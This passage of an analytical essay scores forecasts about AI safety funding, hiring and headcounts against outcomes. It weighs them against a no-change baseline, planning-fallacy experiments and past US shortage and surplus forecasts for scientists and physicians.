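| 2017 | MIRI | target | $1.25m raised | $2.5m | 2.00 | no |
| 2017 | MIRI | target | 21 research staff in two years | 19 | 0.90 | no |
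| 2019 | MIRI | target | 30 research staff by the end of 2021 | about 10 | 0.33 | yes (outsider's count) |
| 2023–24 | Long-Term Future Fund | target | $8.4m spent in 2024 | $5.4m | 0.64 | possibly other months |
| 2025 | MIRI | target | $6m raised | $3.4m | 0.57 | no |
| 2016 | MIRI | budget | $1.83m in 2016 | $1.73m | 0.95 | no |
| 2017 | MIRI | budget | $2.1m–$2.5m in 2017 | about $1.9m | 0.83 | no |
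| 2017 | MIRI | budget | $3.5m in 2019 | about $6m | 1.71 | no |
| 2018 | MIRI | budget | $4.4m–$5.5m in 2019 | about $6m | 1.21 | no |
| 2019 | MIRI | budget | $6.8m in 2020 | $7.7m | 1.13 | no |
| 2024 | MIRI | budget | $6.5m–$7m in 2025 | about $7.1m | 1.05 | no |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | giving | at least $100m in 2022 | $150m–$200m | 1.75 | no |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | giving | $700m in 2023, all causes | about $650m | 0.93 | possibly |
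| by 2024 | Tallinn | giving | at least $42m in 2024 | $51m | 1.21 | no |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | giving | $5m–$15m in the main round | $19.86m | 1.99 | no |
| 2025 | Tallinn | giving | at least $10m to one grant round | over $34m (whole round) | 3.4 | wider |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy's technical team | giving | over $140m in 2025 | $157m | 1.12 | possibly |
| 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | giving | $14m–$28m in the main round | $63.13m | 3.01 | no |

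Some predictions are missing because they have no clear ratio between forecast and outcome. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* forecast $10.5 million for 2017, but nobody made an independent count for that year, and later estimates imply ratios both above and below 1. Open Philanthropy's grant forecasts were probabilities, which need a different scoring method.

The table also leaves out predictions that aren't yet due, even if the outcome has already exceeded them. By November, BlueDot Impact had granted more than twice what Manifund predicted for 2026, so that prediction was too low. But a prediction that is too high can't be marked wrong until the year ends. Including only the results already clear would make the community look more cautious than it was.

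### What counts as optimism

The ratio is easy to interpret for a hiring target. An organisation that hoped for 30 researchers but had 10 was too optimistic about its growth, though it may have had good reasons to change course.

Spending more than budgeted can mean that the planners were too optimistic about costs. The original estimate for the Sydney Opera House was $7 million, but a scaled-down version cost $102 million, 14.6 times as much. MIRI's overspending in 2019 could likewise mean that it had underestimated its costs, or that it had raised more money than expected and chose to spend it.

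Forecasts of the field's size are harder still to interpret. A forecast of fast growth is optimistic about resources, but a low count strengthens the argument that the field is neglected. McAleese counted about 300 technical researchers in 2022, but in the conclusion of *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* he also gives 100 as a "conservative" order of magnitude for all full-time AI safety researchers. The conservative figure also makes the field look more neglected. There is no sign that McAleese chose it for that reason, but a low estimate isn't necessarily less biased than a high one.

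Four of the seven funders' figures in the table were minimums, and giving more than a minimum isn't a forecasting error. The ratios for those four show that funders promise cautiously, but they are weak evidence of what the funders privately expected.

### Comparing the kinds

A sign test assumes that optimistic and pessimistic errors are equally likely, then calculates the probability of a split between them at least as uneven as the one observed. It doesn't take into account the size of the errors, so one very large miss can't determine the result.

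| Kind | Too high (ratio below 1) | Too low (ratio above 1) | Median ratio | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trends | 0 | 3 | 1.84 | 0.25 |
| Outsiders' forecasts | 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Targets | 6 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Budgets | 2 | 4 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Funders' giving | 1 | 6 | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| **All** | **11** | **15** | **1.13** | **0.56** |

Insiders' plans erred in both directions. Targets, budgets and giving are all plans by the people responsible, and together they were too high nine times and too low 11 times. Organisations that needed staff or donations usually got less than they hoped for, while funders who already had the money usually gave more than they had announced. The Long-Term Future Fund's ratio of 0.64 and the headcount's 1.25 (1.28 before McAleese corrected the recount) fit a pattern in which insiders' plans overshoot and outsiders' trend lines undershoot,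 but insiders' plans as a whole do not.

The contrast between targets and funders' giving is the strongest result in the table. If all 14 predictions were independent and the kind of prediction made no difference, a contrast this large would appear about 3% of the time. That figure probably overstates the strength of the evidence, because the categories were chosen after the results were known. Moving the Long-Term Future Fund's plan into the giving category would weaken the contrast.

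The predictions are also far from independent. MIRI made 12 of the 26, including six of the seven targets. Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he finances, account for four of the seven giving figures. The Manifold market and the fund's plan both concerned the same $5.4 million. If each of the ten sources is counted once, by its median ratio, four were too high and six were too low, which is close to an even split.

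Even if the cases were independent, samples this small could show very little. Three trends would all err in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. With seven cases, only a unanimous result would have a probability below 5% of arising by chance. If organisations really did miss three quarters of their targets, all seven would fall short only 13% of the time, so the test would usually fail to detect the bias.

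### Would assuming no growth have worked better?

An accuracy score also needs a baseline for comparison. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that most of the past forecasting exercises he examined had no baseline, such as a simple extrapolation, to show how hard the questions were. For some of the community's predictions, the starting value is known, so they can be compared with the simplest baseline, which assumes that nothing will change.

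| Prediction | Starting value | Actual ratio | Ratio if the author had predicted no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, yearly giving in 2025 | $420m | 1.84 | 4.76 |
| McAleese, researchers in 2025 | 277 | 1.25 | 2.18 |
| MIRI, hiring plan of 2015 | 5 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| MIRI, hiring plan of 2017 | 11 | 0.90 | 1.73 |
| MIRI, hiring plan of 2019 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2024 | $6.67m | 0.64 | 0.81 |

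Both trends were much more accurate than assuming no change, and so was MIRI's 2017 plan. Its 2015 plan was about as wrong as assuming no change, but in the opposite direction. For MIRI's 2019 plan and the Long-Term Future Fund, assuming no change would have been more accurate. Scepticism about predicted growth was therefore justified for some individual organisations but badly wrong for the field as a whole.

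### The planning fallacy

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy in 1979 as the belief that one's own project will go as planned, even though one knows that most similar projects have run late. They distinguished an internal view, in which people work out the steps of their own project, from an external view, in which they ask how long comparable projects took.

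Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students to predict when they would submit their honours theses. On average, the students expected to take 33.9 days but took 55.5. Fewer than a third finished by their best-estimate date. Asked how long it would take if everything went as badly as possible, they gave an average of 48.6 days, still a week too short. The averages leave out four students who hadn't submitted two semesters later, so the true error was larger.

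Students who worked at a steady pace would have done about 61% of the remaining work on their theses by the predicted date. That is close to the median ratio of 0.70 for the AI safety targets, but the similarity may be a coincidence. Students mostly control when they finish a thesis, while an organisation's hiring and spending depend on how many people apply and how much donors give.

In another of the experiments, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 74% of their thoughts were about the future, nearly all of them plans for getting the work done, and only 7% were about past experience. Reminding people of their record didn't help. In a later experiment, students first recalled that they usually finished assignments about a day before the deadline, but their predictions were still too optimistic. The bias disappeared only when they also had to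 describe how the new assignment might take as long as the old ones. Even then, the typical error was no smaller, because more predictions were now too pessimistic.

Publishing a target and promising to report on it may not remove the bias either. Buehler and colleagues told some students that the study's purpose was to check their accuracy, and these students were just as optimistic as the others. MIRI reported on its three hiring plans for years and still missed all of them.

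In the 1994 experiments, outside observers were less optimistic than the people doing the work, but there was no evidence that they were more accurate. Students doing a computer assignment predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. Other students, who had seen information about them, were too pessimistic, predicting 8.5 days. The observers' average error was 2.7 days, compared with 1.8 for the students doing the work, though that difference could be due to chance. *Planning Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the usual advice to ask an outsider, saying that experienced outsiders are often "much less optimistic and much more accurate". The experiments don't test that claim directly, because the observers were fellow students rather than experienced outsiders.

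AI safety's record only partly fits this pattern. MIRI's staff targets were too high, which fits the planning fallacy, and the trend lines were too low, like the observers' guesses. But outsiders on Manifold expected the Long-Term Future Fund to spend slightly more than its own managers planned. Much of the error in the headcount came from an outdated table and incomplete lists rather than psychological bias.

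### Shortages of scientists and surpluses of doctors

Two American forecasts from the 1980s show how predictions of a shortage or surplus can fail. In April 1987 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, issued a study of the supply of scientists and engineers. Wells (1992) told Congress in *NSF Review* that the study projected a cumulative "shortfall" of 692,000 bachelor's degrees between 1985 and 2010. Later versions put the shortfall at 675,000, which is the better-known figure.

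The shortage was supposed to begin in the late 1980s. In 1994 a panel of experts said it had "never materialized" and that many fields had a surplus of trained workers (West, 1994, *Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed*). We can't calculate an outcome ratio because the forecast was for a shortage and the panel reported a surplus. The forecast still had 16 years to run, but the trend was already the opposite of what it predicted.

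The word "shortfall" caused part of the trouble. The NSF used it to mean the difference between a historical or expected value and an actual or adjusted one, so a drop in degrees from their past level could count as a shortfall even if no employer lacked staff. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, took the opposite view, that American schools and universities could supply enough scientists and engineers. It noted that students had historically responded to changes in the market.

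The study also received little outside scrutiny. The NSF told Congress that nine named people had reviewed it, seven of them from outside the agency. Wells reported that eight of the nine said they hadn't given formal comments, and the ninth couldn't remember. By 1991 a congressional committee was investigating whether politics had influenced the prediction (Mervis, 1991, *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage*). A National Academies committee later recommended that the NSF collect data and leave forecasts to others, to avoid a possible conflict of interest.

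In September 1980 a federal advisory committee forecast that the United States would have 70,000 more physicians than it needed in 1990. Without "early and strong interventions", the surplus would reach 145,000 in 2000, according to *The Expanding Physician Supply and Health Policy*. The committee expected a total of 643,000 physicians in 2000, according to a National Academies volume.

Green, Dodoo and colleagues (2004) found in *The Physician Workforce of the United States* that this total was within 5% of the actual number, measured by the committee's own method. The surplus is much harder to check, because it depends on how many physicians the country needed. The committee's figures imply a need for 498,000, based on its estimates of how much illness there would be and how much care that illness would require. Even if the estimate of need was exactly right, a 5% error in the total would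 be about 32,000 physicians, or 22% of the predicted surplus.

Experts kept disagreeing about that need. A 1994 study projected a surplus of 165,000 for 2000, and a 1995 study argued that the predicted surpluses shrank or vanished with newer population figures. By 2004, a draft report for a federal council projected a shortage of about 85,000 by 2020. Green and colleagues advised against claiming a shortage or surplus "with even moderately distant forecasts".

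These cases don't show a general lean towards optimism, since one forecast predicted a shortage of people and the other a surplus. They suggest that AI safety's headcounts are more trustworthy than its claims about talent and funding gaps. A headcount can be wrong because it misses organisations, but predicting a gap also requires guessing how much the field needs.

### Other explanations for the pattern

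People remember dramatic failures. Muehlhauser observed that writers who think long-range forecasting works list a few forecasts that came true, while sceptics list a few that failed badly. Surprises are also more likely to be written up than years when funding goes as expected. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, from 2023, reports large changes in that year's funding that turned up during research on something else and seemed surprising enough to write about.

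Selective memory can't explain much of the table, though. The two most famous disappointments, the loss of FTX's wealth and the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team, aren't among the 11 predictions that were too high. MIRI's targets come from a series of fundraising posts and updates it published in both good and bad years.

Missing records are a more serious problem. An organisation that plans to hire two people and hires three has no reason to announce either number. If five such targets had been published, the count would be six missed and six met. Organisations that closed without reporting their results are also absent from the record. Nobody knows how many there are of either kind, so the true share of missed targets could be higher or lower than six in seven.

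Changes in what people count, and when, have a larger effect that is easier to measure.

| Prediction | Ratio in the main table | Ratio with a different count |
|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers in 2025 | 1.25 | 0.95–1.12 (same kinds of organisation) |
| Technical organisations in 2025 | 2.79 | 1.16 (starting from the fuller list) |
| Yearly giving in 2025 | 1.84 | 1.71 (the two main sources only) |
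| Five funders in 2024 | 0.70 | 1.61 (fuller totals for two funders) |
| MIRI's 2025 fundraiser | 0.57 | 2.7 (with gifts after the deadline) |

With these alternatives, the median for trends falls from 1.84 to 1.16, so the trend lines seem too low mostly because of wider definitions and better lists. McAleese also gave a looser estimate of past growth, 10% to 30% a year, and expected it to continue. Starting from 300 researchers in 2022, that gives 399 to 659 in 2025, a range that includes the outcome of 604. Definitions can also lower the ratio. The forum reader's forecast for five funders in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* looks too high only because the later tally left out much of what two of them gave.

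Large donors make all the funding totals unstable. Open Philanthropy accounted for $80 million, or 58%, of the reader's $137 million forecast. If a funder of that size gives twice the predicted amount and everyone else gives as predicted, the total is 1.58 times the forecast. Open Philanthropy's decision to expand in 2025 also largely determined how well Todd's trend scored. Such decisions can cause large errors in either direction, so a few years of rising budgets can easily make forecasters look as if they habitually underestimate funding.

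A better test would start from a complete list of predictions made before anyone knew the results. Manifund's mid-2026 figures for ten funders come close, because they cover the whole of 2026 and include funders that may fall short as well as others that have already exceeded expectations. Several of the figures come from the funders' announcements, so scoring all ten in 2027 would test the funders' predictions as much as Manifund's.
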